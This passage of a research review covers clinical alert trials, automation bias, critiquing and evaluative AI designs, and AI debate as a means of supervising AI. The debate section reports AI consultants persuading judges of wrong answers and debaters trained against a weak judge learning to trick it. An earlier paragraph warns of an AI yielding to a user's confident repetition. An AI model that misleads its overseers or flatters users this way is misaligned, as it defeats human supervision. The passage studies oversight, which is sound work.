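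Clinicians in the alert group saw a pop-up warning that the combination was "completely prohibited except in cases of urgent need" for the antibiotic. They could get around it by either phoning the pharmacist or entering that the antibiotic was for preventing Pneumocystis pneumonia, a lung infection that mainly affects people with weak immune systems. No other typed reason worked, and clinicians used this one for only seven alerts.

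The block changed behaviour far more than the alert that only required a response. Clinicians reordered the drug within ten minutes after about 43 percent of the block's 194 alerts, compared with 86.5 percent of the 148 control-group orders that would have triggered one. Strom and Schinnar write that the block made clinicians 88 percent less likely to reorder, but this is the reduction in the adjusted odds. The share of orders that clinicians re-entered was about half that of the control group. The effect was greatest in the first three months and then steadily declined.

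The hospital's ethics board had been so sure the alert would work that it questioned whether it was ethical to leave the control group without it. The board stopped the trial after about six of the planned seven months because four patients in the alert group did not receive on time the drugs they needed. One waited three days for the antibiotic, and another, who was critically ill, did not receive it as a preventive treatment. Two went without warfarin, one for a day and the other for three days.

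None of the four suffered an infection or clot that the researchers could trace to the delay, and Penn Medicine said none came to harm. The board therefore acted because of the risk of harm. The alerts involved only 52 patients, so about one in 13 had a treatment delayed or missed. Strom and Schinnar say it is unclear whether the benefits outweighed this risk, because nobody had reviewed how many patients who received both drugs later bled.

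The measure of success also hid the problem, because the researchers counted any case in which a clinician didn't reorder the drug within ten minutes as a desired response. That included clinicians who gave up on a dangerous combination and clinicians who gave up on a drug the patient urgently needed. The researchers could distinguish the two only by separately checking the patients' treatment, which they had planned to do from the start. Many hospitals that install such alerts see only how often doctors comply.

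Allowing exceptions was not enough either. Doctors who give this antibiotic preventively are usually trying to prevent Pneumocystis pneumonia, so the critically ill patient probably qualified for the one reason the window accepted. A busy resident who reads the word "prohibited" may not look for the exception.

### What people have to answer for

Psychologists have studied why having to justify oneself sometimes reduces automation bias and sometimes doesn't, often using simulated flights. *Automation*, Skitka's study for a NASA project, tested 80 students, who kept a marker on a moving target while watching gauges and a map. Half had a computer aid that announced events and told them which button to press. These students knew that the aid could be wrong and that the gauges were always right. Still, they followed an average of 3.92 of the six instructions that contradicted the instruments.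 They also missed an average of 2.44 of the six events the aid failed to announce, compared with 0.18 for students without the aid.

Even so, students with the aid responded correctly to more events overall, 88.7 of 100 compared with 83.7 without it, because the aid was usually right. Ideally, requiring people to justify their decisions would keep that benefit and make them check the aid more often.

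*Accountability and Automation Bias* (Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, 2000) used a similar task and varied what participants would have to justify. Some were accountable for their overall performance and others for the accuracy of their responses to events. Both groups missed fewer events and followed fewer wrong instructions. Accountability for response speed or for how well they tracked the target did not have this benefit. People put effort into whatever they expect to have to defend, and checking an instruction against the gauges does not make them respond faster.

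The same distinction applies to the reasons doctors type. If a department uses them to judge whether a doctor treated the patient well, the doctor has an incentive to check the software. If the department instead counts overrides and asks the doctors with the most to explain themselves, it holds them accountable for compliance, and they can protect themselves by following the software even when they suspect it is wrong.

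Accountability also changed behaviour in most later, smaller experiments, though it did not always make people more sceptical. In *Does Accountability and an Automation Decision Aid's Reliability Affect Human Performance*, 52 students identified targets in a simulated combat task with an aid that was right either 60 or 80 percent of the time. Students with the less reliable aid made more mistakes, but not if they were accountable for their performance. In *Accountability Increases Resource Sharing*, 40 people managed resources with an AI agent, and half expected to have to justify their strategy. That half took longer to decide and shared more with the AI.

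Professionals may be harder to influence. Mosier, Skitka and colleagues found in *Automation Bias* that making airline pilots accountable in a flight simulator had no significant effect on their performance. Pilots who said they felt accountable for how they used the automation did check it more and make fewer errors. But that finding came from an analysis after the fact, and conscientiousness might explain both the feeling of accountability and the checking. Pilots also already answer for their decisions at work, so an experimenter's request may add little.

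Telling people that a decision is theirs doesn't seem to be enough either. BrainFacts' *Why AI Can Push You to Make the Wrong Decision at Work* describes a study of hiring with AI advice in which emphasising the user's responsibility for the final choice didn't help. A statement about responsibility requires no effort from the user at the time, whereas someone who expects to be questioned has to prepare an answer.

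### Reasons for overriding and reasons for accepting

The antibiotic prompt and the drug alerts both require reasons only from doctors who go against the software, which makes compliance easier. As a result, doctors leave a signed explanation when they wrongly override the software but not when they wrongly follow it. A doctor worried about blame might therefore prefer to err by following the software.

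This bias is harmless when the software is nearly always right, as it was about antibiotics for bronchitis. It matters more when the advice is often wrong. Suppose an AI advises doctors on whether each of 1,000 patients with a cough needs an antibiotic. When the doctors don't have to give a reason, they override 10 percent of its correct recommendations and 40 percent of its wrong ones.

Now suppose the hospital requires a reason for every override. Some doctors who think the AI is wrong decide that the disagreement isn't worth the typing, and overrides fall by half, whether they would have been right or wrong. Alternatively, the hospital could require a reason for every acceptance. A doctor who was about to accept that a patient needs no antibiotic has to write why, looks at the notes again and sees that the fever has lasted nine days. Suppose this leads to half as many overrides again,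 with the same mix of right and wrong ones as before. The number of correct decisions would be:

| | AI right in 900 of 1,000 cases | AI right in 600 of 1,000 cases |
|---|---|---|
| No reason required | 850 | 700 |
| Reason required to override | 875 | 650 |
| Reason required to accept | 825 | 750 |

With the more accurate AI, requiring doctors to give a reason when they override it produces the best total, although they then accept 80 of its 100 wrong recommendations instead of 60. With the less accurate AI, the same requirement produces the worst total, and requiring a reason when they accept a recommendation produces the best.

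The pattern follows from the formula for joint performance. If a demand removes a fraction *d* of all overrides, good and bad alike, joint performance changes by:

ΔJ = d·[a·(1 − r) − (1 − a)·w] = d·(a − J)

Requiring a reason for overrides moves the team's accuracy a fraction *d* of the way toward that of the AI alone. This helps only if the team was less accurate than the AI, in which case an autopilot would have helped even more. Requiring a reason for acceptance has the opposite effect if it increases overrides by a fraction *e* without changing the mix of right and wrong ones. Accuracy then changes by ΔJ = e·(J − a), where J is the team's original accuracy and a is the AI's, so the requirement helps only if the team was already more accurate than the AI.

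Requiring a reason, either to override a recommendation or to accept it, can do better than this if it makes doctors more selective. A doctor who knows that the patient had a bad reaction to a drug can type that in seconds, while one who is overriding on a hunch has to think of something to write. Requiring a reason to override should therefore discourage hunches more than well-founded objections. This is the best argument for the requirement, but it fails if the form doesn't accept the doctor's real reason, as in most of the urgent cases in the warfarin trial. Requiring a reason to accept makes doctors more selective if, on a second look, they catch wrong recommendations more often than they start to doubt correct ones. That depends on whether they have something to check the recommendation against.

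Software usually gives no arguments against its own advice, so a doctor who has to justify overriding it must find a reason elsewhere. But a doctor who has to justify accepting an AI's advice can paste in any explanation the AI gives, much as many of the analysts repeated Claude Code's arguments. This problem didn't arise in the trials of the antibiotic prompt and the warfarin alert, because the rules behind them couldn't generate a persuasive paragraph about a particular patient.

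There seems to be no comparable trial yet of clinicians who must justify accepting or rejecting AI advice. Such a trial could randomly assign clinicians to give reasons for overrides, for acceptances, for both or for neither. It could count harmful delays as well as corrected errors, as Strom and colleagues did. It should also compare the typed reasons with the AI's explanations to see how many doctors copied them.

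## AI that questions or criticises the user's judgement

The hospital and clinic prompts collected doctors' reasons without evaluating them. Other systems respond to the user's reasoning by pointing out mistakes, asking questions or arguing back. The oldest are critiquing systems, which date from the 1980s.

*Critiquing systems for decision support* (Irandoust, 2006), a review for Canada's defence research agency, contrasts critiquing systems with expert systems, the standard decision software of the time. An expert system takes a description of a problem and produces a solution, which the user accepts or rejects. A critiquing system also takes the user's own solution and comments on it. For example, an expert system for taxes would calculate the deduction for a home office, whereas a critiquing system would let the taxpayer enter a figure and then flag errors, such as an office larger than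 the flat.

A critiquing system can be useful even with incomplete knowledge, because it doesn't have to solve the problem itself. A spelling checker, the most familiar example, finds mistakes in sentences it could not have written. Irandoust also describes a critiquing system for kitchen design that had only 24 rules but helped both amateurs and professionals.

### The blood-bank experiments

Before a transfusion, a laboratory has to find out which antibodies in the patient's blood could attack the donor's red cells. A technologist mixes the patient's serum with a panel of test cells whose surface molecules (antigens) are known, and works out from the reactions which antibodies are present. If cells carrying a certain antigen don't react, the patient probably has no antibody against it. The work is a long series of such eliminations, and one mistake can make the rest wrong.

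The Antibody Identification Assistant, or AIDA, left this work to the technologist and monitored each step. It objected to five kinds of problem:

- ruling out an antibody that the evidence does not exclude
- failing to rule out an antibody that the evidence does exclude
- skipping part of the procedure, which requires independent evidence against every antibody the technologist has not confirmed
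- giving an answer that leaves some reactions unexplained
- giving an answer that is very unlikely in that patient, such as an anti-E antibody on its own in someone who is Rh-negative

*The antibody identification assistant (AIDA)* (Guerlain, Smith and colleagues, 1995) compared technologists who used AIDA with others who had no decision support. Over four cases, the group with AIDA made significantly fewer misdiagnoses (p < 0.000005). That group also seemed to do better on the one case that AIDA's knowledge didn't fully cover, but the researchers call this only a trend.

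Even a trend is interesting here, because poor automatic proposals had misled the airline pilots in the flight-planning experiment, which Philip Smith also worked on. Guerlain and colleagues argue that people who do the task themselves have a basis for judging the computer's reasoning, while the computer can check theirs for mistakes.

A second experiment compared this approach with a more automated design. Guerlain, Smith and colleagues (2020), in *Dealing with brittleness in the design of expert systems for immunohematology*, describe a pilot study from the 1990s that the journal put online much later. Thirty-two certified technologists used software that either did parts of the analysis when asked or criticised their work as they did the analysis themselves. The first design led to 29 percent more errors than the second.

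Irandoust attributes the 29 percent increase to the case beyond the system's knowledge, and says that the two designs did not differ significantly on the other cases. If so, automation did little harm except on a problem it was not built for. Neither account makes clear whether the increase is relative or in percentage points. If there were 16 people in each group, an extra 29 points on a single case would be about five people, while a relative increase of 29 percent might be only one or two.

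People who chose a meal before seeing the AI's choice had also done the task themselves, yet gave up nearly half of their correct answers when the AI disagreed. The technologists may have been better protected against this because they built their answers step by step and AIDA objected to particular steps. For example, a technologist who ruled out an antibody because two test cells did not react can recheck those two cells if AIDA objects.

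### When to interrupt

A critiquing system can comment as the user works or wait until the user asks for a critique. Irandoust describes a study in which designers asked for a critique too late, after they had built on a poor choice and it had become hard to change. But professional designers found that uninvited comments could break their concentration at the wrong moment. Someone interrupted mid-step may forget what they were trying to do and have to work it out again.

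One compromise is for the system to interrupt only when a choice looks poor and later choices are likely to depend on it, such as when the user wrongly rules out an antibody early in the analysis. The system can show less urgent comments in a separate window for the user to read after finishing a step.

Software that criticises a user's decisions can also improve its comments by asking for more information, but answering takes the user's time. In a study that Irandoust cites, Kuilboer and colleagues had human reviewers stand in for the software and comment on general practitioners' decisions at 87 visits. The reviewers asked for missing information 90 times, and the doctors answered 64 percent of the requests. The reviewers then left 74 percent of their comments unchanged, changed the rest and added 15 new ones. Kuilboer and colleagues warned that software that asked so many questions would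 disrupt the doctors' routine more and that doctors would be more likely to reject it.

### Questions instead of explanations

An AI can also ask a question instead of giving an explanation. In *Don't Just Tell Me, Ask Me*, Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2023) asked 204 people whether statements on socially divisive subjects were logically valid. For example, a statement might claim that crime rose after refugees arrived in a town, so the refugees must have caused the increase. In one condition, the AI would explain that the conclusion doesn't follow, because one event can come after another without being caused by it. In a second, it would use the same information to ask, "If crime rose after the refugees arrived, does it follow that they caused the increase?" In a third, it gave no feedback.

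People who got questions were significantly better at spotting flawed statements than those who got explanations or no feedback. This is more surprising because the AI behind the feedback was always correct, so anyone who believed every explanation would have made no mistakes. People who got explanations must sometimes have rejected correct ones. In the formula for joint performance, *a* was 1 and the questions raised *r*. The questions reduced underreliance, whereas the forcing designs in the meal experiment mainly reduced overreliance.

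People may resist an AI's verdict on a divisive subject but accept the same conclusion if they reach it themselves. That would help when the AI is right, but the experiment can't show what happens when the AI bases its question on a faulty analysis. Asking "Does it follow?" suggests that it doesn't, which may lead readers to reject a sound statement.

Reflection machines extend the idea to professional decisions. Holmberg, Riveiro and Ziemke explain in *How do Levels of Automation in AI-Assisted Decision-Making Influence Cognitive Engagement?* that such a system generates Socratic questions from the data and the decision-maker's analysis. It gives no recommendation. For example, a doctor might propose back surgery because a scan shows a damaged disc. The system could respond that many people with similar scans have no pain, and ask what connects this patient's pain to the disc.

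Holmberg and colleagues see reflection machines as an improvement on designs that make people decide first, where the person and the AI analyse the case separately and the person must then work backwards from the AI's output to understand it. A reflection machine starts from the person's analysis. Their argument is conceptual, and they did not test it in an experiment. The closest test so far is probably the January 2026 experiment on reviewing an AI's plans. Questions about assumptions looked promising there, but the experiment did not confirm that they helped more than an ordinary review. Tutors that withhold the answer ask similar questions, but their purpose is to teach.

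### Evidence for and against each hypothesis

Tim Miller, a computer scientist, proposes that AI give users evidence without recommending an answer. In *Explainable AI is Dead, Long Live Explainable AI!* (2023), he calls the usual approach recommendation-driven, because the AI gives an answer and then justifies it. In his alternative, evaluative AI, the user chooses which hypotheses to consider, the AI shows the evidence for and against each one, and the user decides between them.

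*Visual Evaluative AI* (2024) describes a tool of this kind for skin cancer. It identifies visual features in a photograph and shows which of them count for or against each diagnosis. To measure how strongly a feature counts, it uses the weight of evidence. For a feature E and a hypothesis H, one common form is:

weight = log₁₀ [P(E if H is true) / P(E if H is false)]

A positive weight supports the hypothesis and a negative weight counts against it. Suppose a dermatologist wants to know whether a mole is a melanoma, a dangerous skin cancer, and the tool finds three features. These frequencies are invented:

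| Feature | Share of melanomas with it | Share of other lesions with it | Weight for melanoma |
|---|---|---|---|
| Irregular pigment network | 60% | 15% | +0.60 |
| Several colours | 60% | 20% | +0.48 |
| Symmetrical outline | 30% | 60% | −0.30 |

The weights add up to 0.78, which multiplies the odds of melanoma by six. If one in ten such moles is a melanoma, the odds rise from 1:9 to 6:9, a probability of 40 percent. A recommendation-driven system that reports the most likely diagnosis would call the mole benign and might point to its symmetrical outline. This could reassure a hurried doctor, although a 40 percent chance of melanoma is a good reason for a biopsy.

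An evaluative system would show all three features and leave the conclusion to the dermatologist, who may know something the photograph doesn't show. If the patient reports that the mole has grown recently, and growth is three times as common in melanomas, the odds become 18:9, a probability of 67 percent. The dermatologist can also see that the AI's evidence includes the several colours they had already noticed, and avoid counting them twice. Adding the weights can also count evidence twice, because it is correct only if the features occur independently once the diagnosis is known. If moles with an irregular network usually have several colours too, the total exaggerates the evidence.

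Miller accepts that recommendations may be the best approach in some applications, such as decisions at scale. *What Does Explainable AI Mean in Practice?* (2025), a clinical case study, acknowledges that evaluative AI takes more mental effort and that users may prefer a simple recommendation. It describes the effort as most worthwhile when the stakes are at least moderate, the user is accountable and there is time to explore the options.

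### Does leaving out the recommendation help?

Le, Miller and colleagues (2024), in *Towards the New XAI*, compared an evaluative AI design that used weights of evidence with a design that gave a recommendation and one that gave only the AI's explanation. Participants made more accurate decisions and relied less on the AI with the evaluative design than with either alternative. Underreliance was slightly higher than with recommendations.

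Le and colleagues' result is better than most forcing designs have achieved. Buçinca and colleagues' participants also relied less on wrong advice, but their overall accuracy barely changed. In Le and colleagues' experiments, the errors people avoided must have outnumbered the correct answers they lost. However, several of these researchers helped develop evaluative AI, so tests by other groups would be useful.

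A later experiment gives less reason for optimism. In *Same Performance, Hidden Bias* (2026), 290 people in Britain judged whether a theme was present in a text and picked out the words that supported their judgement. They first practised with feedback and then worked without it. The researchers randomly assigned each person to one of five versions:

- no AI
- a yes-or-no recommendation
- a recommendation with an explanation and signs of the AI's uncertainty
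- a recommendation with the option to explore other interpretations
- evidence and uncertainty to explore, without a recommendation

The main finding is in the title. To separate performance from bias, the researchers used signal detection theory, which distinguishes how well people can tell two things apart from which answer they lean towards. Let H be the share of texts containing the theme in which a reader finds it, and F the share of texts without the theme in which the reader wrongly reports it. The function Z converts each share to a position on the standard bell curve. Then:

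sensitivity: d′ = Z(H) − Z(F)

criterion: c = −0.5·[Z(H) + Z(F)]

A higher d′ means the reader is better at telling the texts apart. A negative c means a tendency to answer yes, and a positive c a tendency to answer no. Imagine two readers who each see the theme in half of their texts:

| | Finds the theme when present (H) | Reports it when absent (F) | Accuracy | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
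| Eager reader | 90% | 34% | 78% | 1.69 | −0.43 |
| Cautious reader | 66% | 10% | 78% | 1.69 | +0.43 |

The cautious reader and the eager reader are equally good by accuracy or d′. But if the theme were a melanoma, the cautious reader would miss 34 percent of cases and the eager reader 10 percent. Two interfaces can therefore score the same in an experiment and have quite different consequences in a clinic. When two evaluative AI designs are equally accurate, which is better depends on whether each makes people more cautious or more eager, and on which mistake does more harm.

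Recommendations may also be more useful in emergencies. *To Recommend or Not to Recommend* (2025) tested with 35 medical providers how AI could support the treatment of traumatic injuries. One version summarised the relevant information and the other also recommended a treatment. Providers were more likely to decide correctly with both the summary and the recommendation than with no AI. This doesn't prove that adding the recommendation is better than giving the summary alone, but it doesn't support leaving the recommendation out either. Providers disagreed sharply about whether they wanted recommendations.

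Omitting the AI's recommendation may also help people build skills. *To Recommend or Not to Recommend* cites an earlier experiment on nutrition decisions in which people who saw only the AI's explanations learned more than people without AI. If that result generalises, this design could be worth using for learning even where it doesn't affect immediate decisions.

### Responding to what the user thinks

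An evaluative system generates its evidence without the user's input, as Holmberg and colleagues point out, and presents it while the user is analysing the case. The evidence therefore doesn't depend on what the user has already worked out. A dermatologist who has misread the pigment network gets the same list of evidence as one who has read it correctly, and has to find the mistake alone.

*Contrastive Explanations That Anticipate Human Misconceptions Can Improve Human Decision-Making Skills* (2024) proposes contrastive explanations, in which the system predicts what a person would probably answer and explains how the AI's reasoning differs. For example, if most people would expect a taxpayer to deduct the whole cost of a home office chair, a tax program could explain why the rule allows only part of it. Compared with explanations that defended only the AI's choice, contrastive ones significantly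 improved people's own decision-making skills without reducing accuracy. Users don't have to type anything, which makes the method easier to use. However, a prediction about most people will be wrong about some of them, perhaps most often about experts.

Ma, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Human-AI Deliberation*, instead built a system that broke a decision into parts, asked the person for an opinion on each part and compared these opinions with the AI's. The person and the AI could then discuss where they disagreed and revise their positions. A language model conducted the conversation, and a separate model trained for the task made the predictions.

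The study tested the deliberative AI on graduate admissions. An admissions reader might think that an applicant's low grades matter most, while the AI gives more weight to strong recommendation letters. An ordinary assistant would show only that its assessment is more favourable, and the reader would have to accept or reject it as a whole. The deliberative AI lets the reader agree about the letters, explain that the applicant changed subjects after a bad first year, and leave the rest of the assessment unchanged.

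In this exploratory test, people relied on the AI more appropriately and performed better than with conventional explanations. The design is plausibly better than a yes-or-no choice because users can reject one wrong element and keep the others. But the system combined asking for opinions, splitting up the decision, conversation and an AI that could revise its answer, so the experiment can't show which of these features mattered.

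An AI that can revise its judgement may do so for a bad reason. Giving way makes sense when the user supplies a fact the model lacked, such as the change of subject. If the AI gives way merely because the user repeats a view more confidently, the user will feel they have won an argument, and the AI will have stopped correcting them.

### Devil's advocates and opposing diagnoses

A devil's advocate argues against a position whether or not it is wrong, so that others have to defend it. In *Enhancing AI-Assisted Group Decision Making through LLM-Powered Devil's Advocate*, Chiang, Lu and colleagues (2024) gave this role to a language model in groups that were receiving recommendations from another AI. They tried four versions, in which the advocate opposed either the other AI's recommendation or the group's majority view, and either took part in the discussion or made its case without responding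 to replies.

The devil's advocates that argued against the AI's recommendation showed some potential to help groups rely on the AI more appropriately. The advocates usually didn't add much to the workload people reported, and people rated those that could reply as more collaborative and of higher quality. It seems to matter whether an advocate challenges the AI or the majority. A group may already contain someone who doubts the majority, but its members may all be inclined to accept a computer's recommendation.

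Other proposals build disagreement into the advice. *Judicial Protocols in Diagnostic AI*, a 2025 workshop paper by Fregosi, Natali and Cabitza, criticises "oracular" systems that give doctors one authoritative diagnosis. Its "judicial" designs give two competing diagnoses, each with a persuasive but fallible justification, and the doctor decides between them like a judge. One version uses a single system to offer both diagnoses, while the other uses two systems that each defend their own. Research on whether this kind of debate helps people find the truth has mainly used AI systems that argue opposite sides before a human judge.

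Fregosi and colleagues planned to compare these designs with ordinary advice among medical students and clinicians. They would measure accuracy, confidence, and whether participants felt that a decision was their own and that they were responsible for it. Those feelings may be a poor guide to the AI's influence, since the analysts who worked with Claude Code often considered a recommendation their own when the agent had shaped it. The plan also puts all five cases with ordinary advice before the five with judicial advice, so practice or fatigue could be mistaken for an effect of the design, as Fregosi and colleagues acknowledge.

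### When the objector is wrong

If the AI is often wrong when it disagrees, any of these designs will waste people's time and talk them out of correct answers.

Let *g* be the share of objections that are justified. After a justified objection, the user corrects their answer with probability *u*. After a mistaken one, they abandon a correct answer with probability *v*. The average gain in accuracy per objection is then:

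g·u − (1 − g)·v

Objections help only if:

g > v/(u + v)

When the AI disagreed with participants in Chen and colleagues' meal experiment, *u* was about 0.42 and *v* about 0.46. With those values, slightly more than half the objections must be justified. The AI offered those participants a different choice rather than criticising theirs, so the threshold for a critic could be higher or lower.

This is a serious difficulty for a devil's advocate that opposes every decision. Suppose people are right 80 times in 100. Only 20 of the advocate's 100 objections will be justified. A critic that objects to 16 of the 20 wrong answers and mistakenly to four of the 80 right ones does far better:

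| | Objects to everything | Objects selectively |
|---|---|---|
| Objections per 100 decisions | 100 | 20 |
| Share of objections that are justified | 20% | 80% |
| Wrong answers corrected | 8 | 7 |
| Right answers abandoned | 37 | 2 |
| Final accuracy | 51% | 85% |

Real people would soon stop giving way so easily to someone who always disagrees. But if they discount all objections equally, *u* and *v* fall in proportion, so the damage shrinks but never becomes a benefit. To break even, people who are right 80 percent of the time would have to give way four times as readily when they are wrong as when they are right. Chiang and colleagues' results suggest that groups can be somewhat selective about when they give way, perhaps because one member can often answer an objection that another can't.

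The blood-bank results are the best evidence that a critic can avoid these losses. AIDA intervened only when a technologist broke one of its rules, and even on the case its knowledge didn't fully cover, its users seemed to do better than technologists without it. Le and colleagues' experiments are also encouraging, because overall accuracy improved despite a small rise in underreliance, the kind of harm the objection predicts. Danry and colleagues' experiment doesn't test for these losses, because the AI never raised a mistaken question.

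It is doubtful whether such results carry over from one design to another. Among the experiments they reviewed, Raees and Papangelis counted seven in which an intervention made people's reliance on AI more appropriate, five in which it made reliance less appropriate and six without a clear effect. The interventions varied widely, so the count is little evidence about AI that criticises the user's judgement.

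Twenty of the 22 experiments also used novices, who may be the worst people to test an objector on. A certified technologist who knows why she ruled out an antibody can dismiss a mistaken objection in seconds, which keeps *v* low. A crowdworker who has no particular reason for an answer may find a mistaken objection the most convincing argument available.

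## AI systems that argue opposite sides before a human judge

A person who receives a mistaken objection may be unable to tell that it is mistaken. Debate is meant to solve this problem by having two AI systems defend opposite answers to a question and attack each other's case. A person who doesn't know the answer reads the exchange and decides which answer is right. Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed the method in 2018 as a way to supervise AI systems that know more than their supervisors. Michael, Mahdi and colleagues explain in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (2023) that debate should lead judges to the truth as long as "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie".

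Researchers usually compare debate with consultancy, in which a single AI argues for one answer while the judge questions it. They assign the consultant the wrong answer half the time, and it has to argue for it as well as it can. The agent that argued to the professional analysts for randomly chosen methods was similar to a consultant, except that neither of its options was wrong.

### One question in two formats

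Michael and colleagues used human debaters as stand-ins for future AI systems that argue well. The debaters had read a science-fiction story, but the judge saw only their arguments and the passages they quoted. Software highlighted genuine quotes, so debaters could not pass off invented ones as real.

In one story, "The Cool War", a Russian spy called Pashkov sells small arms to two Cuban agents, and the question was why. Debater A defended the correct answer, that Pashkov wanted to use the Cubans as scapegoats for his own plans. Debater B argued that he wanted them to cause trouble for the Americans.

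The judge started at 50 percent for each answer. In the first round, A quoted a report that the two Cubans had been arrested with a store of weapons and that they blamed "a fat little Russian" for framing them. B quoted Pashkov telling the Cubans, "We favor any disturbance close to the United States." The judge overlooked the weapons in A's quote, moved to 70 percent for B and asked both sides for more.

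In the second round, A pointed out the oversight, and the judge moved to 60 percent for A. A then quoted a passage in which Pashkov, who has taken an invoice from the Cubans, leaves it in a stolen car, and noted that B's evidence came from earlier in the story. The judge ended the debate 99 percent sure that A was right.

In a consultancy on the same question, the consultant defended B's answer to a different judge and relied on the same remark about the United States. The judge asked what someone defending the other answer would quote. The consultant mentioned the arrests but left out the planted invoice and the Cubans' claim that someone had framed them. After the consultant's eleventh turn, the judge chose the wrong answer with 60 percent confidence, suspecting that some evidence was missing.

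Michael and colleagues picked this example to illustrate the difference, but the problem was common. In 52 percent of the consultancies that judges got wrong, the judge had failed to get the key evidence from a dishonest consultant. Unlike an opposing debater, a judge who hasn't read the story doesn't know what to ask for.

### Judges who could not see the story

Michael and colleagues collected 413 debates and consultancies with 19 people, 12 of them student debaters at New York University. In 163 of these sessions, GPT-4 argued and a person judged. *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024) used a newer version, GPT-4-Turbo, with 21 trained human judges and 47 questions about similar stories. Before each turn, the system wrote 16 drafts and submitted the one that another model rated most persuasive.

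| Experiment | Debaters | No help | Consultancy | Debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Michael and colleagues | People | n/a | 74% | 84% |
| Michael and colleagues | GPT-4 | n/a | 80% | 78% |
| Khan and colleagues | GPT-4-Turbo | 60% | 78% | 88% |

Michael and colleagues did not test judges without help, but their judges nearly always began close to 50 percent. Debate did significantly better than consultancy when people did the arguing, and again when GPT-4-Turbo did. The difference was not significant with GPT-4.

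GPT-4 was a poor debater. It quoted less than half as much of the story as people did, and 35 percent of what it quoted in debates was repetition. In its debate about Pashkov, both sides kept returning to the same sentence about the United States. It was also bad at persuading judges of wrong answers. When GPT-4 acted as a consultant, judges were right 87 percent of the time if it argued for the wrong answer and 74 percent if it argued for the right one. When human consultants argued for the wrong answer, judges were right 60 percent of the time.

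Debate seems to work in these experiments because it makes checking easier for the judge. Judges of the human debates saw only 3.5 percent of the story on average. Each debater had a reason to search the rest for evidence against the other side, so the judge only had to compare a few passages. The court reviewers who worked from highlighted passages had a similar advantage, although nobody searched for passages that contradicted the AI.

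The comparison with consultancy overstates the benefit of debate, however, because few people would choose an adviser that is wrong half of the time. If an AI answered these questions correctly more than 84 percent of the time, people would be right more often if they accepted all its answers unread than if they judged the human debates. Debate is more useful where nobody can establish how often the AI is right, or where its training might have rewarded misleading people.

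### When judges already have opinions

*AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025) tested factual claims about COVID-19, a subject on which many people already have views. Some judges held views that matched the scientific consensus, and others were sceptical of it. Quality filtering left 448 debate sessions and 448 consultancy sessions.

Debate led to more accurate judgements than consultancy in both groups, and the benefit was larger for judges with mainstream views. Those judges were also less likely to give up a correct belief after a debate. When they were wrong both before and after a session, their confidence rose more with consultancy (20.0 percent) than with debate (9.9 percent). Sceptical judges changed their minds in similar ways under both formats.

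The judges of the COVID-19 claims, unlike the judges of the stories, could have heard about the subject elsewhere. That matters because earlier experiments gave mixed results when debaters had no private text to quote from. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, tested this situation with 507 human judgements on ten little-known scientific and technological subjects. People who have one false belief about a subject may have others. For example, someone who believes that supersonic airliners never existed will probably also be wrong about how the United States regulated them in the 1970s.

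The researchers arranged for about half of the judges to start with a mistaken general belief. Each judge chose between two specific statements, read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, and chose again. Each copy had three turns of at most 100 words. Accuracy rose from 41.3 to 57.6 percent (p = 0.028). With consultancy, accuracy did not change significantly (51.3 to 48.8 percent).

This is better evidence for everyday use than the story experiments, because the debaters had no hidden text. But judges chose between two options, so guessing would give 50 percent accuracy, and they finished less than eight points above that. The debate group also started ten points below the consultancy group, so it had more mistakes to correct. Carro and colleagues report that the benefit carried over to related questions, where accuracy rose from 50.6 to 58.4 percent, but that change was not statistically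 significant.

Combining several people's judgements helped more. When the researchers weighted the votes of several judges, accuracy rose from 45.8 to 65.3 percent. Khan and colleagues also combined judges, giving confident ones more weight, and accuracy rose from 88 percent to between 95 and 98 percent. Both methods require several people to judge every question.

### Can a persuasive debater win with bad arguments?

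One objection to debate is that judges may choose the more persuasive AI over the better answer. A more capable AI would then only get better at persuading judges to accept wrong answers. Supporters reply that its opponent also becomes more capable, and can point out flaws that the judge would have missed.

Khan and colleagues tested this by making debaters and consultants more or less persuasive, using AI judges for most of the work. They measured persuasiveness with Elo ratings, the system used to rank chess players. Let E_C be a debater's rating when it defends correct answers and E_I its rating when it defends incorrect ones. When two copies of the same debater face each other, the chance that the judge picks the correct answer is:

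accuracy = 1 / (1 + 10^((E_I − E_C)/400))

The judge's accuracy depends only on the difference between the ratings for the correct and incorrect sides. If a new model is 100 points more persuasive on both sides, the judge is no more likely to be fooled. An advantage of 200 points for the correct side gives an accuracy of 76 percent, and an advantage of 350 points gives 88 percent. Extra skill therefore improves accuracy only if it adds more persuasiveness to the correct side than to the incorrect one.

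As debaters became more persuasive in these experiments, the advantage of defending the correct answer grew and AI judges became more accurate. More persuasive consultants made AI judges less accurate, because a judge who hears a consultant argue skilfully for the wrong answer hears no opposing argument. The debate result was similar in a smaller test with human judges, who did worse with two weaker debaters, although those debates used different questions.

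Several conditions favoured this result. The models had learned to be honest during training, which may have made them better at defending the truth. Khan and colleagues say it is unclear whether debate would work with deceptive models. They also made the debaters persuasive by choosing among drafts rather than by training them to win, which can encourage a model to exploit the judge's weaknesses. Carro and colleagues cite a 2026 experiment by Wells and colleagues in which training with a weaker AI judge improved accuracy in mathematics, but the debaters also learned to trick the judge.

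An able opponent can also fail to find the winning reply. Khan and colleagues found that in 67 percent of the debates their human judges got wrong, the debater with the correct answer had chosen its quotes poorly. In 25 percent, the judge had misread the debate or missed important evidence. A better debater might avoid the first kind of error, but even a perfect reply won't help a judge who skims it.

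The reply to the persuasion objection therefore depends heavily on evidence that debaters can't fake. Khan and colleagues note that without verified quotes, the debater with the wrong answer could make up a story in which it was right. In their test, AI judges were most accurate when they saw only the quotes, less accurate when they saw both quotes and arguments, and least accurate when they saw only the arguments.

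### Evidence with and without a verdict

In *Human-AI Complementarity*, Jain, Bridgers and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2025) found a similar pattern in people checking facts. They asked crowdworkers whether each of 1,918 sentences from answers by Gemini, Google's AI model, was accurate. They also built an AI fact-checker that split a sentence into claims, searched the web, selected quotes, explained its reasoning and gave a verdict. They ran it 50 times on each sentence and used the share of runs that agreed as its confidence.

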